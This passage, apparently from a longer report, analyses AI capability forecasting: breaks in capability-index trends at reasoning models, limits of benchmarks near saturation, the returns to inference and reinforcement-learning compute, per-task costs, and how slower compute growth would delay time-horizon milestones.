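Two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions on three metrics: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an item-response index of mathematics questions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. In the September data, Capabilities Index scores rise 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is clearer that progress sped up than whether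 it did so suddenly or gradually.

The fourth metric, an index based on WeirdML, showed no break. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break hard to detect.

An earlier test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That date deserves little weight, because the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The 2026 study is stronger because it tests how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

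However, the three metrics may not be independent evidence. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the index and the time horizon could share a measurement error. The absence of a break on WeirdML is consistent with this possibility.

### METR's index, and ability in human hours

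METR's Capability Index has a narrower scope than Epoch AI's index. Kinniment and colleagues present it with METR's time horizons in an update on abilities relevant to AI research and development. Epoch AI designed its index to capture general capability, so it also includes tests of skills such as understanding video. Because the two indices overlap in programming but differ in scope, steady progress on each is a partly separate finding.

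Item-response models can also use individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* does this with METR's data, giving each task its own difficulty. By this analysis, METR's horizons apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length. Some tasks are much harder than others that take people equally long, and these lower the average success rate. Accounting for them shortens the 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

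Researchers can also convert ability scores into human completion times. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty from AI results alone and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. The conversion gave a doubling time of about six months for the 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, which suggests that the conversion is unreliable for short tasks.

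According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Claude Opus 4.6 scores five points more than GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the rule predicts about four and a half hours, but METR estimated 12 hours. METR revised its task suite between the two measurements, which may explain some of the difference, but a fixed rule is still unreliable for converting distant index scores into hours.

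### Above the hardest benchmark

A benchmark measures ability precisely only when a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. On ARC-AGI's curve, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 11, which is most of a year's progress. A few faulty questions could easily hide or create that 11-point difference.

Item-response theory measures this precision as information, which for one item equals α²p(1 − p). The resulting curve, described under *a benchmark is a sensor*, shows where on the ability scale an item is useful. At a score of 99%, an item gives about a twenty-fifth of the information it gives at 50%. If a model answers everything correctly, its results set a minimum for its ability but no maximum. To limit this problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

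Nearly all models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its difficulty estimates for them as probably too high.

Existing benchmarks could not usefully measure models at the distant headroom marks. A model 100 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty would fail about one question in 1.3 billion, and on WeirdML it would fail one in 3,000. The index has no maximum score, but measuring such a model would require much harder tests and a series of intermediate models to link those tests to today's.

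### Benchmark selection

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that models haven't saturated, and researchers often build new ones from tasks that current models fail. The hard end of the scale therefore reflects the weaknesses of particular model generations. If developers fix one of those weaknesses, scores can rise on several benchmarks at once, while abilities that no benchmark covers stay the same.

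*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for a related problem, tuning models to particular tests, by fitting abilities separately to benchmarks whose results leading companies publish and to those whose results they don't. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, or about three index points, a difference that chance could explain. This is mild evidence against heavy tuning. The comparison doesn't address selection for difficulty, which affects both groups.

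### Uneven skills

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming specialist, scores 95.6 on the index, while Yi-34B, a general model, scores 117.0. They came out on the same day in November 2023 and are about the same size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that several Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse at identifying where photographs were taken. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

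A single benchmark can measure more than one ability. Ai2, a research institute, found that the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test mostly measure safety, while the harmless ones are more closely tied to general reasoning.

The slope of ability scores against compute depends on the mix of tests. If extra compute improved mathematics more than other skills, adding mathematics benchmarks would make the slope steeper. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions.

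### The same scores on a stretched scale

Test scores alone don't establish equal intervals, so rescaling the index could remove most of the acceleration. Record-setting models without reasoning reached 137.6, and those with reasoning started at 136.6, so the two groups hardly overlap. A new scale could match the index up to 137 and count each further point as 6/14 of a point. On that scale, both groups would improve by 6 points a year, and only the initial jump would remain.

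| | Original index | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 147.9 |
| ARC-AGI's difficulty | 145.4 | 140.6 |
| ARC-AGI's slope above 137 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Predicted score | 97% | 97% |

The other predictions don't change either, as long as every benchmark's curve steepens in the same way above 137. But if ability rises linearly with log compute on the original index, then on the new scale the line bends at 137 and rises less than half as steeply above it.

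The original scale is simpler, since it doesn't require every benchmark to change slope at the same level of ability, but that isn't a strong reason to prefer it. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic curve with straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good.

This matters for the headroom marks. The estimate of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from Llama models that score between 96 and 129. Today's best models score above 160, so applying the estimate to them assumes that a point represents the same difference in ability in both ranges.

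## Adding compute spent on reinforcement learning and inference

The slope of 9 index points per tenfold increase in compute applies to pre-training. Compute spent on reinforcement learning and inference also raises scores, but along different curves and at different costs, so a forecaster can't simply count it as more pre-training compute.

### Ways to spend inference compute

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so inference compute grows with the number of tokens. A model can use more tokens by reasoning for longer, which lets it correct mistakes before it answers. Users can also run many independent attempts at the same problem and keep one that passes a check, such as a set of software tests. A model can also work as an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit of perhaps millions of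 tokens. Users can combine these methods, for example by starting ten agents on the same task.

### Coverage from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts have the simplest mathematics. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

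The chance of failing to solve a single problem falls exponentially with the number of independent attempts. If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000.

The unsolved share of a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, because the problems differ in p, the model's chance of solving them on a single attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p under 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), with b > 0, integrating it from 0 to 1/k gives a power law, with the unsolved share proportional to k^−b.

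The table compares one problem with an invented benchmark that has the same average success rate on a single attempt. The benchmark's density is 0.3 × p^−0.7, so b is 0.3.

| Attempts | Coverage of one problem with p = 23% | Coverage of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 56% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 94% |

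Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of problems left unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) proves that a power law arises if the density of single-attempt success rates across problems follows a power law near zero, and that under mild conditions this is also necessary. The paper also tests this explanation on 128 problems from MATH. The failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts on each problem, while the average over all of them followed a power law.

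Those data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems on one attempt and 56% within 250. The best system at the time solved 43% on one attempt.

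The power law stops holding if some problems are practically impossible for a model. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps, the model gets each one right 10% of the time, and nothing reveals an error until the end. Then a single attempt succeeds with probability 10^-30. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes up for one step, so even 10^20 attempts would almost certainly fail. A better-trained model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed on 4% of single attempts.

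### When nothing can check the answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct. Without a checker, some other method has to pick out the correct answer. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a reward model, a second network that scores answers. When they increased the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting gains little from extra attempts because a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common.

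Even automatic checkers make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. An error rate that hardly matters for ten attempts can ruin a search through billions. If a model finds a correct answer once in 100,000 attempts and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, about 100 wrong answers pass for every correct one. Scaling repeated sampling by many orders of magnitude is therefore most promising where checking is nearly perfect, as with formal mathematical proofs.

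### Larger budgets for newer models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of spending on more recent models. The main experiment tested three versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The paper also drew on two cybersecurity benchmarks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which brought the total number of models to 12.

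In the main experiment, each model had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times typical defaults. When its working text grew too long, the model replaced older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each one was correct.

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

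| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
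| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens. The benchmark looks saturated in the third column only because its usual budget was already close to the maximum. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems.

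McFadyen and colleagues then divided the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, greater reliability on all but HealthBench, and greater efficiency on only four. A test with a small token budget can miss much of the improvement, since newer models do best on hard tasks that take many tokens.

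The results also depended on how the models used the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain is inflated, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct. Splitting one long attempt into ten shorter ones raised the share of these questions solved from 42% to 61%, again with credit for any correct answer. Splitting added only three points on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. It generally helped newer models less than older ones.

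### The slope for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students. One plots accuracy against inference compute, and the other plots it against reinforcement-learning compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord (2025) infers in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis covers about two orders of magnitude.

On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, but on the reinforcement-learning chart only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 model fits this estimate quite well, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold.

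Ord then compares these slopes with pre-training, in which compute grew about 100-fold with each GPT generation. Ord estimates that the equivalent increase in inference compute is roughly 1,000-fold. For reinforcement learning, Ord doubles the orders of magnitude, which gives a millionfold increase. The inference estimate may be too high. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which implies a 630-fold increase. The trade-off that Jones measured in Hex implies about 225-fold.

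Under Ord's estimates, spending all the extra compute in only one way would give the following number of GPT-sized steps.

| Extra compute, in orders of magnitude | Pre-training | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +11 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| +20 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The table assumes that all three relationships continue unchanged. The AIME charts are weak evidence for this because no model can score above 100%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also warns against relying on slopes read from a few points on an unlabelled axis. It adds that while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

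Because reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, scaling it up at first added little to the total. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord expected the other leading companies to get perhaps one more tenfold increase that added little to total compute. Growth in capability indices hasn't slowed since, but this is weak evidence against his forecast, because pre-training improved quickly in 2026.

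### S-curves and their ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had access to the numbers missing from OpenAI's charts, because they ran their own experiments. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted the success rate R to reinforcement-learning compute C with an S-curve:

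R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

In one set of experiments, the best recipe had a B of about 2. To go from 20% to 80% of the possible gain, (C/C_mid)^B must grow 16-fold, so compute must grow 16^(1/2) = 4-fold. OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 is far shallower. If it has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute gives a B of about 0.33. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's chart covers two models and may reflect changes in tasks and methods. Still, the sixfold difference in B suggests that the 10,000-fold figure is specific to OpenAI's early models rather than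 general.

A steep curve also approaches its ceiling sooner. With a B of 2, only a millionth of the possible gain remains at 1,000 times the midpoint compute. The small model's best recipe had a ceiling of 61%, which more of the same training could not pass. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the final layer, and larger batches and longer reasoning also helped. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

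A long extrapolation therefore depends mainly on how fast developers can raise the ceiling, which these curves can't predict. The test on the largest run covered a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, a tenth of the distance to the +3 mark. The newer *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both S-shaped and straight-line laws as local approximations. How well its fitted curves predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

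Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can produce some of the same gains. A forecast that adds the full benefit of both will therefore count some gains twice. In mathematics, training usually raised success on a single attempt but lowered coverage after 1,024 attempts. The trained model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question, down from 3.2. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. Training therefore sometimes increases the number of problems a model can solve with repeated attempts, and sometimes only reduces the number of attempts it needs.

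### Whether inference spending bought recent progress

If companies have achieved better scores mainly by spending more on each answer, progress could slow when the answers become too expensive to use. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from. On hard MATH problems, the score rose by 34 points. Ord, who wrote the paper, attributes 6 of these to better answers of the same length and 28 to reasoning about 30 times as long, so longer reasoning accounts for 82% of the gain. Its share was 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock AIME. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the split depends on a fitted trend line.

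Ord's later essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines what models cost to run on METR's tasks. Ord divided the spending a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near their longest horizons, they cost $13 and $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but notes that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the expensive o1.

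AI can cost more per task without becoming less economical. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a one-hour task costs $3 in compute and $120 in wages, and a ten-hour task costs $30 and $1,200, the compute cost has grown tenfold but is still 2.5% of the human cost. On this view, only gains that require spending a larger fraction of the human cost should count as inference scaling, because only they reduce AI's cost advantage over people.

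A more detailed analysis on Redwood Research's blog tested this with METR's data. For successful attempts at tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, the latest models cost about 3% as much as people, and this percentage hadn't risen from one model to the next. Time horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the analysis ignored cost or counted only successes that cost less than 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of what a person would cost.

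The analysis also explains why Ord's figures are so high. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method therefore uses a budget large enough for those long tasks, but divides it by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while under Ord's method it takes a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

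Redwood Research's figures are biased in the other direction, since a model may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Failed attempts also cost money. At a 50% success rate, if failures cost as much as successes, including them doubles the cost per success to about 6% of the human price. Counting failures raised the costs of several reasoning models but didn't produce an upward trend. Redwood's analysis is better evidence than Ord's chart because it covers more models and uses the costs of individual attempts. Reasoning models use far more tokens than their predecessors, as Ord says, but on METR's tasks the spending on tokens has been small compared with wages and hasn't driven the trend.

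The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, for about a third of the price. The decline may be slower outside benchmarks, because small models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks. Adding the full decline to the headroom marks would count cheaper hardware twice, since the marks already include it.

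### Paying once or at every use

A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but it pays for inference with every answer. If training takes T operations, and the model gives n answers that take I operations each, the total is

total compute = T + nI

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and its average answer is 5,000 tokens long. Each answer then takes about 10^15 FLOP. If a billion people each ask three questions a day, the model gives roughly a trillion answers a year, which take about 10^27 FLOP. Suppose training the model also took 10^27 FLOP. Making every answer 100 times as long would then raise the year's total compute for training and answers about 50-fold, and the company would have to pay for the longer answers again the next year. Making only one answer in a million 100 times as long would raise the total by 0.005%.

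The inference compute per answer therefore depends on how many answers share the budget. The next table shows the compute per answer for a yearly inference budget of 10^27 FLOP, and then for budgets that reach the distant marks.

| Answers per year | FLOP per answer today | At +11 | At +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion | 10^15 | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| A million | 10^21 | 10^32 | 10^41 |
| One | 10^27 | 10^38 | 10^47 |

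A company that spent today's whole budget on one problem would already use more compute on it than each of a trillion answers would get at the +11 mark. That compute could only go into parallel work, because a single chain of reasoning at 100 tokens a second would take about 1.6 million years to use 10^27 FLOP. Parallel attempts need a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, so the value of these inference budgets depends heavily on whether a computer can check the work.

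More inference can't replace training indefinitely, either. MIRI finds that, for models from every period it examined, performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. The exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude applies only before scores level off.

If a company's total compute rises tenfold and the number of answers it generates stays the same, it can use ten times as much compute for training and ten times as much for each answer. At MIRI's exchange rate, the extra inference is worth another 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, so the combined gain could be up to 1.7 times the gain from training alone. If the number of answers also rises tenfold, compute per answer stays the same and inference adds no further gain.

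Whether to add this bonus depends on which curve the forecaster is extending. The slope of 9 index points comes from models that don't reason at length, so it leaves out most of the benefit of inference compute. The recent trend in time horizons already includes longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, so adding the bonus would count those gains twice.

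## Dating the gains when compute growth slows from exponential to linear

A forecaster has to assume a growth rate for compute to turn a headroom mark into a date. Compute has grown exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor every year. If it grew linearly instead, adding about the same amount every year, the distant marks would be billions of years away rather than decades.

### Exponential and linear growth

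Let capability be A + k log₁₀ C, where k is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If compute multiplies by g every year, then C = C₀g^t after t years, and the gain is

k log₁₀(C/C₀) = kt log₁₀ g

This is a straight line in time. Fourfold growth gives a gain of 0.6k every year for as long as it lasts.

Now let each year add only the starting amount, so that C = C₀(1 + t). The gain is k log₁₀(1 + t), and it grows at a yearly rate of

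k / ((1 + t) ln 10)

When compute grows linearly, the gain in year t shrinks as 1/t for large t. The hundredth year adds as many operations as the first, but they increase the total by 1% instead of 100%. At the 9 index points per tenfold increase in compute estimated from Llama models, fourfold annual growth adds 5.4 points every year. Linear growth adds 2.7 points in the first year, 0.4 in the tenth and 0.04 in the hundredth.

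The same problem arises if capability follows a power law in compute. If capability is proportional to C^a, it grows exponentially when compute does, but when compute grows linearly, capability grows as (1 + t)^a and its percentage growth again falls as 1/t.

The table gives the years needed to reach each increase in compute, in orders of magnitude.

| Growth in compute | +1 | +2 | +3 | +11 | +20 |
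|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 | 18 | 33 |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 23 | 42 |
| 1.3-fold a year | 8.8 | 18 | 26 | 97 | 176 |
| Starting amount added each year | 9 | 99 | 999 | 100 billion | 10^20 |

Slow exponential growth and linear growth take almost the same time to produce the first factor of ten, so a decade of data might not be enough to distinguish them. Yet the exponential reaches the +11 mark within a century, while linear growth takes about seven times the age of the universe.

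### Constant and growing flows

A company that keeps a fixed set of chips can perform the same number of operations each year. Its cumulative compute grows linearly, but a training run of fixed length can use no more compute than before. Only a model that kept training year after year would have linearly growing training compute. If factories instead produce the same number of identical chips every year, the number of working chips grows linearly until old ones start to wear out. If chips last five years, the number levels off at five years' production.

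Flat spending is less restrictive than either, because a dollar buys more compute each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year. At that rate, a flat budget would buy 1.3 times as much new compute each year as the year before, which is still exponential growth.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives the compute that builds up from a constant yearly supply of physical resources, mainly energy. If efficiency doubles d times a year, adding up each year's output gives

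C(t) = C₀(1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d ln 2))

As d approaches zero, this becomes the linear case, C₀(1 + t). With one doubling every two years, compute reaches 10 times its starting level after 4 years, 100 times after 10 years and 1,000 times after 17 years, compared with 9, 99 and 999 years in the linear case.

Lu applies the formula to loss with a compute exponent of 0.063. Over ten years, the loss above the irreducible floor falls by 25% with a doubling every two years, but by 14% with no doublings. With the corrected Hoffmann exponent of 0.178, it falls by 55% and 35% respectively.

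Some of the doublings that Lu cites are much faster. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU fell more than 280-fold in about two years, or about four doublings a year in performance per dollar. But that figure includes better algorithms, so a forecaster can't use it to date milestones measured in raw compute. Hardware doublings are also limited. The 200-fold improvement left for conventional 16-bit chips is 7.6 doublings, which would take 15 years at one every two years. By then, the accumulated compute would be about 575 times the starting amount, and each further year would add 200 times the starting amount. The total would take 26 years to grow tenfold and another 259 years to grow tenfold again.

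### How fast compute is growing

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) compares two rates for raw compute, 3.51-fold and about 4.2-fold a year. The lower rate comes from a line fitted to twelve frontier models and depends on which models are included. Starting from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, these rates lead to runs of 2.4 × 10^31 and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP in 2035, a difference of only 0.7 orders of magnitude. Even at the lower rate, a 2035 run would need about 400 times as much energy as a 2026 run if chips became 200 times as efficient.

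OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Power tripled each year, so it accounted for about 80% of the growth on a log scale, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest. Most of the growth so far has therefore come from bigger budgets, and Lu's efficiency doublings become essential only when those budgets stop growing.

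The world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025, more slowly than OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry only while there is compute left to take over. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the total, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that they can grow no faster than the industry, but slowing from fourfold to threefold growth would delay the +11 mark by at most five years.

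### Money, power and lead times

Limits on spending could cause a sharper slowdown. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, quadrupling compute annually requires spending to grow 3.1-fold a year. OpenAI's spending would then reach about $150 billion in 2027, $470 billion in 2028 and $1.5 trillion in 2029. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks that sustaining fourfold growth after the leading companies have used up their room to expand would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. If spending levelled off instead, compute growth would drop toward 1.3-fold a year, adding about a fifth as many orders of magnitude annually as fourfold growth.

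Tripling power capacity every year is just as hard to sustain. At that rate, OpenAI would have 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that all the world's data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, or about 3% of global electricity, up from 1.5% in 2024. OpenAI's plans imply a slower pace. It expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year.

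Construction takes time even when money and power are available. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an analysis by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who expect lengthening lead times to slow compute growth. For example, a company might want to see the results from each new cluster before it orders one four times as large. If the wait between order and results lengthened from one year to two, its compute would double each year instead of quadrupling.

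### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown of this kind would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

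dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β)E^λ. This rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, E. If A grows faster than that, A^(−β) falls faster than E^λ rises and the growth of A slows, while if A grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. At recent growth rates, the growth rate of A moves halfway to its steady value within months.

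Let p be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute increases by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, which grows at rate g, then

growth rate of the horizon = p(1 + λ/β)g

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so p must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so if one halves, the other does too. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

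Whitfill and colleagues estimate p at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the horizon grows as research compute to the power of about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed.

The second equation leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them and let their number keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

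### The check on Llama and Qwen models

To test whether p is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

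One shared slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 90.6% of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (a partial R² of 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because the largest Llama model had relatively little training text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss under Hoffmann's formula, which raised R² to 0.949.

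Some flattening remained, and a curve that allows for it fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. The test is inconclusive because it covers only two families and because other theories could also produce a constant p.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In this scenario, compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

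Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the growth rate halves when a target is one seven-month doubling away, the delay is seven months, but if the target is six doublings away, the delay is three and a half years. Flattening returns lengthen the delay, since each doubling of the horizon then needs a larger increase in compute. With the curved fit, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

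However, the proportional rule is unsuitable for linear growth in compute because it assumes that algorithmic progress has settled at a steady exponential rate. Under the second equation, algorithms can keep improving even when experimental compute is constant. The next table compares the rule with solutions to the original equations, starting from a horizon of 27 hours and assuming β = 1.

| Target horizon | Fourfold growth in compute | Linear growth, proportional rule | Linear growth, original equations |
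|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.5 years | 7 years | 3.4 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 3.5 years | 130 years | 27 years |

Growth in the horizon still fades as 1/t under linear compute, but from a higher level than the rule implies.

### Did compute keep up in 2026?

The doubling time of horizons has since fallen from seven months to 3.6. For the proportional rule to hold, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year, which it almost certainly didn't. Epoch AI expected compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow roughly fourfold again in 2026, and Davidson writes that growth has accelerated in research labour but not in compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic.

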